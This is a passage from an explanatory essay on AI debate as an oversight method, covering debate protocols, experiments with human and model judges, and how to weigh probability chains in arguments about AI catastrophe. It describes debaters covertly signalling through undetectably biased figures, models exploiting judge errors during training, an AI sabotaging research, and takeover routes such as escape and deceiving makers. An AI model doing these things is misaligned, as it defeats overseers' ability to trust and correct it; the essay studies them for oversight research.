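In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol they called doubly-efficient debate, because neither the debaters nor the judge need unlimited computing power. One version handles steps that are only probable. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out roughly like this:

1. Debater A claims that a process would end in "yes" with a probability of at least two-thirds.
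2. At each step, A states how likely the step is, given how the earlier ones turned out.
3. The two debaters jointly draw a random number that neither controls, and the draw decides whether the step happens.
4. Debater B can stop at any step and say that A's figure is wrong. The judge then tests that one figure, and the result decides the debate.
5. If B never objects, the outcome of the last step decides the debate.

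If A honestly gives each of the twenty steps a probability of 90%, the draws reach the catastrophe only about one time in eight. A therefore usually loses, as it should, even though B has nothing to object to. To win two-thirds of the time, A would have to claim about 98% for every step, and B could challenge any of those figures. The draws are a mechanical version of what a judge does when imagining 1,000 worlds and counting how many reach the end.

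The guarantee holds only if small errors in the steps don't grow too much by the end. A number K sets the limit: if every step's probability is wrong by at most δ, the final probability may be wrong by at most Kδ. For a chain that needs all twenty steps, K can be as high as 20. The protocol sets d at 150K, which is 3,000 here. The judge then has to detect an error in A's figure as small as

1 / (4d) = 1/12,000,

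and testing one step takes

192 × d² × log 100 ≈ 8 billion

samples of human judgement. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably use far smaller ones. But the number of samples grows with the square of K, so doubling the length of a chain can quadruple the work of checking one step.

The samples also measure people's opinions, which may be wrong when the question is a forecast. No one can check a forecast about a clash between two navies by rerunning the clash a thousand times. If people overestimate how likely each step of a story is, this debate will end in the same mistake.

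A debater can also shade each figure by less than the judge can detect. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this shading to give the judge information about a different question while the verdict stays correct, and that the total information can grow with the number of rounds. For example, a debater arguing about a trade deal could use tiny, consistent biases to hint that the rival government is hostile. As a partial remedy, they suggest looking for errors that lean the same way over several rounds in a row. This would also suit a forecasting chain, where slightly inflating the estimate for every link does more damage than making occasional large mistakes in both directions.

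Another drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that A has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. That is easy for twenty steps, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that for harder problems this version may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when a short version exists that another AI could follow.

### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

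Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, again lets debaters explore only part of a long argument. The prover splits its claim into subclaims. The estimator then gives a probability for each subclaim and each combination of subclaims, so it can account for subclaims that tend to be true or false together. The prover picks a subclaim and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debaters repeat these steps until they reach a claim a person can judge. The prover earns rewards for correctly identifying the estimator's errors.

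An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, with neither side knowing which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover can't give better estimates, so it has almost nothing to gain by disagreeing. The estimator's view that the conclusion is wrong therefore stands, and it wins without finding the false subclaim.

The forecasting chain should have the same result. The estimator puts each step at 90% and the whole chain at 12%, and the prover can't improve on either figure. However, the proofs cover questions that human judgement answers with a fixed yes or no, so they don't establish this result for forecasts.

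Some true arguments lose as a result. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, all true, and its conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator can give each step a 95% chance of being true, which is only slightly wrong, and claim that exactly one step fails, with each step equally likely to be the one. Under these estimates, the conclusion is certain to be false.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. If the probability of each subclaim is wrong by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion may be wrong by at most ρε. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is:

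- An argument that needs all of its n steps has a ρ of n.
- A claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, has a ρ of 4. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

A prover that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim is guaranteed a reward for honesty, whatever the estimator does. An honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward with a manageable amount of extra computing, even if the prover's argument is unstable and obfuscated. But a true argument that has no stable version loses, because the judge can't tell it from a false one. The paper defends this result by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

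The first version of the proof mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who joined the paper for the July 2026 revision found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

The computation that the proof allows the estimator grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so a prover would have to present twenty steps in groups. Grouping doesn't make a chain look sturdier. If the prover halves a sixteen-step chain four times, ρ is 2 at each level, and multiplying across the four levels gives 16, the same as for the ungrouped chain.

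*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) turned the demand for stability into a rule of the debate. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in single subclaims. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there.

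They illustrate this with 99 published papers. If a debater says that 66 of them support a claim when most don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If the debater says that 50 do, a single misreported paper may be enough to create a false majority, and a random check of one of the 50 would find it one time in 50. The first argument has a sensitivity of about 4, and the second has a sensitivity of 50.

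A chain that needs all twenty steps has a sensitivity of 20. If the limit is 4, a debater who offers it loses before anyone checks a step. If the limit is 20, the chain is allowed, the opponent picks a step, the judge finds it likely and marks it true, and the first debater wins. Repeating the debate wouldn't help, since every step is likely. So the worry about checking one step applies to this protocol too, unless the limit is strict. A strict limit also rejects a chain of twenty near-certain steps, because sensitivity depends on the argument's structure, not on how certain each step is.

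Li and colleagues improve on the earlier guarantee in one respect, since theirs holds for each question instead of on average. They also prove that no protocol of this general type can do substantially better if its only access to the human judge is through questions and answers. An argument in which everything has to hold takes more checking to trust, even under cleverer rules.

The scoring treats claims of danger and claims of safety differently. Suppose any one of ten routes would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A debater who says all ten are open has a sensitivity of 1, because the conclusion is false only if all ten claims are false. A debater who says all ten are closed has a sensitivity of 10.

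Debate itself would be only one part of a case for trusting an AI system. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Four things have to be true:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
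3. It stays that way while in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

If each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. The last condition leaves more room for error in the others, because the company can arrange its work so that no single false answer does great harm. The sketch was offered as a list of problems to solve rather than a finished case.

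### Experiments with human and model judges

The experiments have used much simpler arguments than these. In early ones, the debaters had read a long story, and the judge, who hadn't, had to answer a question about it from their arguments and quotations. Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In both studies, judges answered correctly more often with a debate than with a consultant, a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong.

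Part of that benefit comes from each debater finding the passages that help its side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Judges still did better with debate than with a consultant, but not reliably better than when they answered alone. A forecasting chain is closer to these problems than to the hidden story, because no passage contains the answer.

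In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They used disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate beat a single adviser by 4 to 10 percentage points. It helped the sceptics too, but less than the others.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. They chose their judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main condition, two copies of a strong model each took three turns of at most 100 words.

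| Study | Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story | People | 74% (consultant) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | Models | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues, facts | People | 41.3% (before the debate) | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, facts | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% (before the debate) | 90.4% |
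| Carro and colleagues, facts | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% (before the debate) | 79.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, facts | Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% (before the debate) | 47.5% |

The improvement for human judges in the 2026 study is real, but they were right only 57.6% of the time, and guessing would be right half the time. That accuracy is too low to rely on for an important decision. A consultant gave no improvement. Judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was some guide to accuracy. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma, a much smaller model, almost certainly isn't.

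*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three pairs and made no difference in two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judges tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it.

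Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This is encouraging because short debates use fewer resources, but the result may not carry over to forecasts, because an objection to a program can include an input that makes it fail, whereas an objection to the claim that a trade dispute would lead to a naval clash rarely comes with anything so easy to check.

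Debate has also begun to show results in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic greatly delayed this and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training on the true answers.

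The judge also favoured longer objections, so in early runs without a word limit the critics wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words fixed that, but it also stopped critics from explaining complicated objections properly.

The judges in these experiments were never asked to assess a forecast or a long causal chain. The mathematics problems take several steps to solve, but each step is either valid or not, and the judge ruled only on the final answer. Carro and colleagues say their questions are hard because of the subject matter and don't require many steps of reasoning.

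Some evidence suggests that language models commit the conjunction fallacy. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 the Linda problem, and it chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller", as most people do. The problem is famous, so the model may have been repeating discussions of it. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that models' probability estimates for single and combined events were often inconsistent with each other, in ways that resemble human errors. Those models are far weaker than today's, and neither study used them as debate judges. It remains uncertain whether a current model, after hearing both sides of a twenty-step argument, would rate the whole chain as more likely than its least likely step.

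### What policy debate can and can't teach

In both kinds of debate, debaters do what wins, such as speaking fast in college debates or writing long objections in the mathematics experiment. They don't have to intend to deceive anyone. A policy team learns a judge's tastes from the judge's published philosophy and a few dozen rounds, but an AI debater in training can face the same judge many thousands of times, so it is likely to find weaknesses that no human team would notice. If the judge gives too much credit to chains that end in extinction, training will probably produce such chains.

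Judges of policy debates and judges of AI debates both depend heavily on what the debaters say. A policy judge holds back an obvious objection out of fairness. A judge of AI debates often has no objection to hold back, because these debates are meant for questions beyond the judge's knowledge. But a person judging an AI debate who does see a missing link has no reason to stay silent, since the purpose is to get the right answer and fairness to the AI systems doesn't require silence.

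Policy debate and prover-estimator debate differ most in how they treat unanswered arguments. By custom, a policy judge accepts a link that the other team didn't answer. In the 2018 form of AI debate, an argument similarly stands if the opponent can't find the faulty step. Prover-estimator debate does the reverse, and lets the estimator's doubts stand if neither side can find an error in them. A policy judge who adopted that rule would let the affirmative say, "I can't tell you which of these six links will break, but I'd put each at about 60%," and would expect the negative to show which figure was too low.

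AI debaters can also narrow the debate to one point without conceding the rest. A human policy debater who spends five of six minutes on the link between a trade deal and military contacts concedes nearly everything else. The rules of an AI debate can even allow one debater to question a separate copy of the other, which hasn't heard the debate and so can't adjust its answer to fit the arguments made so far.

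Experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge is right. Nobody can do that for a policy debate about nuclear war, so the ballots from the national finals show only how judges reason. Being able to measure accuracy is an advantage of AI debate as a research method, but we can learn little from these experiments about questions whose answers nobody knows. A system that has learned to be honest about mathematics might still argue for whichever forecast its judge prefers.

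The protocols also produce yes-or-no answers, while a policy judge has to weigh a small probability against an enormous harm. Doubly-efficient debate, for example, distinguishes a probability above two-thirds from one below one-third. In the farm bill example, the plan raised the chance of nuclear war from about 0.039 to 0.043. To detect that difference reliably by random sampling, a judge would need roughly 20,000 complete runs with the plan and 20,000 without it. Multiplying the stated probabilities is much easier, provided both debaters have had a chance to challenge them.

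When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further, although it helps people with the Linda problem, which has a provable answer. Judges in policy debate vote without conferring, which may be the better procedure for disputes about facts or forecasts.

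A panel of copies of one model is much less useful than a panel of independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the errors of judges built from the same Qwen3 model were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges provide about as much information as 1.04 independent judges. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one model deliberate, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models did better.

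### Designing an AI debate about a forecast

Anyone who wants AI systems to debate a long causal argument has to combine results from different settings. The advice below is a reasonable starting point, but each part includes a step that these studies haven't tested.

| Advice | Support | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Require a conditional probability for every step and a running total | The chain rule; the proof for doubly-efficient debate | Whether judges then decide better about forecasts |
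| Let the opponent dispute the probabilities without having to find a broken step | The proof for prover-estimator debate | Whether it works on forecasts |
| Limit how much may depend on any single step | Li and colleagues' proof | Where to set the limit, and how many true warnings it would reject |
| Check beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, and that the judge checks its claims | Elasky and colleagues, on code and logic | Subjects where nobody can run a test |
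| Limit the length of speeches | Kenton and colleagues, on mathematics | A limit for each step instead of each speech |
| Have several people vote separately and weight them by confidence | Carro and colleagues, on facts | Vivid stories, which may make the wrong judges confident |

These measures can conflict. A critic with 150 words to answer a twenty-step chain has seven or eight words per step, so a limit on the whole speech would favour whoever offers the longer chain. Allowing 150 words for each disputed step would avoid that, but a critic might then dispute all twenty. The judge could allow challenges to only three steps, so the critic would have to choose the ones that matter most.

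Numbers make a short challenge more useful. Suppose one AI defends the farm bill chain by giving each of its six links a probability of 0.6, for a total of 0.047. Its opponent accepts five of the links but argues that the chance of a clash growing into a war is only 0.3. The judge only has to settle that figure to have an estimate for the whole chain. If the opponent is right, the total falls by half, to 0.023. Without numbers, the judge would learn only that one link was weaker than it looked.

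The limit on sensitivity needs the most care. A judge who applied it strictly would have rejected the warning about spray cans and the ozone layer, which had five steps and needed all of them. The chemists could have met a stricter standard by offering several independent measurements for each step, so that no step depended on a single measurement. A debater with a long chain should therefore have the chance to add support before the judge rejects the argument. A rule based only on the number of steps would still exclude the ozone warning, so the judge would also need to weigh the support for each step.

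A first experiment could avoid the problem of unknown answers by using a simulated world, such as a complicated board game played by computer programs. Researchers could run the game 100,000 times to find how often a given sequence of three, six or twelve events occurs. Two AI debaters who know the game well would then argue about how likely that sequence is, before human judges who don't know the game. Some judges would hear ordinary prose, and others would see the probabilities and running total. Each judge would estimate the probability of the sequence, and researchers could compare the estimates with the true frequency. If errors grew with the length of the sequence for judges who heard prose but not for those who saw the numbers, that would support the first row of the table. Researchers could also show the same recordings to AI judges to test whether they rate a sequence as more likely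 than one of its events.

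## How to judge arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe

Some researchers fear that people will lose control of advanced AI systems altogether, and the most careful version of their argument is a chain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, as the chain rule requires. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on this danger. He estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the result.

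| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands what power would do for it, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would never seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than versions that would, but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
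| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what the future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40% because he saw reasons on both sides. He expected a completely safe system to be very hard to build, because developers reward AI systems for behaviour they can measure and don't directly choose the goals behind it. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and testing should reveal many problems before release. If premise 3 holds, he thought somebody careless would probably deploy a dangerous system, unless smaller accidents had already made people cautious. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.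 A world that had suffered that much damage could still ban the systems responsible.

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the 5% estimate. Using his lowest and highest plausible figures for each premise, he got an overall probability of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the premises exclude, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

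Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the argument and give their own estimates. In the twelve reviews it published, the estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was about 3%. Much of the gap comes from premise 5, which Thorstad put at 0.5% and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at 95%.

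The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, the same questions. Their median probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the rest (25%, 5% and 40%). Those medians multiply to 0.2%, but the group's direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Kokotajlo's figures also multiply to less than his overall estimate, 44% against 65%. Medians need not multiply to the group's overall estimate, and Kokotajlo's total may include other routes to catastrophe. Still, both gaps are in the direction we would expect from Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, so a judge should always ask for the direct estimate too.

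### Crossing off the steps that have happened

By December 2026 the first two premises are close to settled. AI systems already outdo most specialists at some research and hacking tasks, and companies give them long jobs to plan and carry out. As for incentives, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $20 billion by the end of 2025. Somebody with a strict definition of "the best humans" might hold back a little on premise 1. With both set to 1 and the rest left alone, the argument gives

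0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

Carlsmith's other figures need revising too, even though they were already conditional on the first two premises, because they assumed only that such systems would arrive at some point before 2070. He was more hopeful about premise 3 because fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers have much less time to prepare, and more than forty years remain before 2070 in which something can go wrong. If AI also speeds up AI research, there will be less time between a first accident and a much worse one.

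Some evidence points the other way. Researchers can now test real systems that they had to imagine in 2021. Millions of people have also used AI agents without a trillion-dollar disaster, though this is only mildly reassuring because the systems in premise 5 would be far more capable than today's.

A judge who raised premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% would get 22%, while one who cut both to 25% would get 4%. So a judge can learn that two of the six steps have happened and still estimate no more than the original 5%, though doubt about those two steps is no longer a reason for such a low estimate.

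How much a person should change their mind depends on which steps they doubted. The table uses some of the reviewers' figures, but with the probability of each of the first two premises set to 1.

| Reviewer | Product of the original figures | With premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 69% | 81% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5% | 10% |
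| David Wallace | 2% | 21% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace, a philosopher of physics, had a low total largely because he gave premise 1 only 10%. (He gave no figure for premise 6, which the table treats as certain.) His figures now imply twice the risk that Carlsmith's do. The superforecasters' total hardly changes, because they already expected powerful AI and doubted that it would overpower anyone. Arguing with them about how fast AI is improving would therefore do little to change their estimate.

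### Where the argument resembles a disadvantage

Policy debate judges will recognise some of the weaknesses in arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. One, which Grace (2022) describes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is the use of "goal-directed" in two senses. Companies have good reason to build AI that pursues goals in the ordinary sense, such as getting a program to run. The danger comes from AI that would try to control the world for the sake of a goal, and evidence that the first kind is profitable isn't evidence that anyone will build the second. A debater makes the same mistake by linking two pieces of evidence that use "conflict" in different senses.

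The meaning of "power" can shift too. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results that people cite to show that agents with many different goals would seek power. In one of these results, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed roughly that in certain simple environments the best strategy for most goals is to keep more options open, which is very different from overthrowing a government. A person who cites the theorem in an argument about extinction still has to show that trained AI systems behave like the ideal agents in the proof, and that keeping their options open would mean disempowering people.

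Carlsmith himself says the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also admits that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues he met because they were worried about AI. Debate has a similar selection problem when teams rank their own judges.

Someone can find gaps in a chain of argument without rejecting its conclusion. Grace herself puts the chance of extinction at 19%, according to the question-and-answer page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

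### Where it doesn't

A disadvantage has to show what a plan adds to a risk. Carlsmith was estimating the risk itself, so arguing that a plan makes no difference to it doesn't rebut his estimate. Uniqueness matters only when somebody uses his argument to support a particular law.

In a debater's story of how a war starts, the people involved mostly want to avoid the war, and any of them might stop it. In Carlsmith's chain, from premise 4 onwards, an AI is working to bring about the next step. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The AI's efforts make the later steps more likely if the earlier ones happen, but they don't support premise 3, where the argument first has to show that there would be such an AI.

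There may also be many routes to catastrophe. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) describes several ways an AI could get free of human control. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, under pressure from competitors, or because they wrongly believed it was safe. It might then gain power through hacking, manipulating people or biological weapons, and a group of AI systems might succeed where one couldn't. Suppose there are four ways to get from serious damage to full disempowerment, each with an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 59%, and using that for premise 5 raises Carlsmith's original total from 5% to about 8%. The increase is modest because all four routes require someone to build the same dangerous system first, and adding routes doesn't make that more likely.

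In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one can predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Someone playing a top chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that they will lose. The book's detailed story about an AI called Sable is meant as one way a catastrophe could happen, not as a forecast. The chess comparison is a good answer to critics who only attack the details of a takeover story. But the chess program is much stronger than its opponent and was built to win, and sceptics doubt both of these things about AI. An argument that doesn't state the steps is also harder to test, as was Georgetown's claim about complexity in the 2012 debate final.

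Soares had already challenged the form of Carlsmith's argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he repeats Yudkowsky's complaint that multiplying moderate figures for many steps gives a low answer whatever the subject. He then turns the method round. Suppose that for humanity to survive, all of these must be true:

1. There are at least twenty years to prepare (50%).
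2. The technical problem is pretty easy (75%).
3. Researchers take it seriously and are good at it (60%).

This chain puts the chance of survival at only 22.5%, while Carlsmith's puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. A judge who accepted both would leave the remaining 72.5% unaccounted for. The estimate therefore depends largely on which outcome is assumed to need a series of successes.

Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that survival might not need all three. A mediocre research community could solve an easy problem, for example, or a short deadline could turn out to be long enough. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all three are necessary, and that otherwise humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Survival then comes to

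0.6 × 0.225 + 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46,

twice Soares's illustrative figure. Carlsmith also thinks some stories deserve to have their steps multiplied. His example is winning the lottery and then having lightning strike you during a shark attack.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what would happen after a first AI disaster. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone, so the world may never get a survivable warning. He also expects the world would waste such a warning, as he thinks it did with COVID-19. Carlsmith believes an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke bans on research and perhaps threats of war against anyone who continued it. Soares's first point affects how likely premise 5 is if premise 4 is true, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect it. A judge could compare how governments responded to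 past disasters, including Chernobyl, which Carlsmith mentions in support of his view.

### Ten steps to a reassuring answer

Sceptics also multiply the probabilities of successive steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Each probability in the paper assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

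| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running them costs less than a human worker | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widespread | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
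| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4%. None of them looks absurd on its own, but their geometric mean is about 58%, and a mean of 90% would have given 35%. We can't be very confident in an answer that depends so much on how cautious we are at each step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did use conditional probabilities. For instance, they thought that a world with very cheap chips would face a higher risk of war and of disruptive regulation. But they seem to have missed how much timing matters. Their last five steps give a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment over twenty years. If the earlier steps succeeded within seven years, there would be less time for a derailment, and the same yearly risks would leave a 71% chance of avoiding them all.

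Critics also asked whether AI would help bring about the later steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had allowed for help from weaker AI, and didn't expect it to dramatically speed up the building of factories and power plants. That may be right about construction, but it is less convincing for the first three steps, which are mostly about research.

Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, and its requirements are demanding. But a judge might now give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, a figure in the middle of one prominent group's current range. To stay below 1% for 2043, that judge would have to give the remaining steps, including robots and cheap computing, less than a 2% chance of following in the next fifteen years. The forecasters remarked that their result was much lower than their intuition, and it isn't safe to assume that the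 intuition was wrong.

### AI 2027 and the trouble with detailed scenarios

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. In the story, AI agents speed up AI research, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and superintelligence soon follows. In the darker of its two endings, competition with China keeps anyone from slowing down, and an AI that has deceived its makers eventually wipes out humanity.

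Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls this a work of fiction and compares its appeal with the Linda problem. He supposes that it needs eight independent things to happen, generously gives each a 5% chance, and gets

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004,

or four in 100 billion. He says he is much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The multiplication gives far too low a probability. If the first step had a 5% chance and its success made each of the other seven 50% likely, the result would be about one in 2,600, which is ten million times higher. The product is also the probability of one exact story, while most readers care about the chance of anything about as bad. Marcus makes a better point when he complains that the scenario lists ever more impressive AI agents without really explaining how each leads to the next.

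He also says, correctly, that one late step delays all the later ones, but the catastrophe could still happen at a later date. Critics of scenarios with specific dates should say whether they think a step will be late or will never happen, because the two call for very different responses.

A scenario with dated predictions at least lets people check the early steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The best score on one programming test was 74.5% by the middle of the year, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the $18 billion forecast. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. They published the figures so that others could check their grading.

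Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. On 10 November, they and their colleagues revised their forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect AI to make human researchers unnecessary at an AI company in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

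Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. METR spent eleven weeks there, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current increase. That implies a speed-up due to AI of

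1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

Both the 1.9 and the 80% are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, notes that METR's range for the 1.9 was 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. With 1.1 and the same 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be only 8%. METR described the 80% as a guess, and its public report leaves out the detailed evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the change. Even so, Marcus was wrong to expect that agents would spend years as demonstrations while their bugs were being fixed.

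Soares argues that when the first stages of a forecast come true, whoever chose the stages probably had some insight, so the later ones deserve higher probabilities. Kokotajlo's record supports giving him this credit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 forecast of the next few years as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of them. But that record shows he can predict what AI will be able to do. The later stages depend on what goals AI systems will have and how governments will react, and success at predicting results on programming tests is much weaker evidence that he can predict those.

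### The same checks on arguments against regulation

Opponents of slowing down AI have chains of their own. A common one goes like this:

1. A law slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on.
2. A Chinese company takes the lead.
3. The lead gives China's government lasting dominance over other countries.
4. The result is a disaster.

The strength of the first link depends on the plan. Lifland and colleagues want a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. If China joined and kept to the agreement, the chain would fail at its first link, so its defenders need to argue that China would refuse or cheat. The first link is much stronger as an objection to a law that binds only American companies.

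The second raises the question of uniqueness. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Faster American progress would then help China too, and a slowdown that left time to improve security might protect the American lead. Marcus thinks China will catch up whatever happens, in which case a law would mostly affect when it does.

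A judge can check whether someone's view of the third link, that a few months' lead would let one government dominate the world, is consistent with their other views. Someone who accepts this link can't easily also say that AI could never give anybody enough power to disempower humanity. The two claims aren't identical, because a government already has an army, but most of the reasons for doubting premise 5 in Carlsmith's argument also apply to this link.

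"Disaster" can also mean several things, from America losing influence to a permanent world dictatorship, and each needs its own probability. Suppose the law raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 15% to 30%, a lead has a 40% chance of producing lasting dominance, and dominance has a 25% chance of ending in something as bad as Carlsmith's catastrophe. The law then adds

0.15 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.015,

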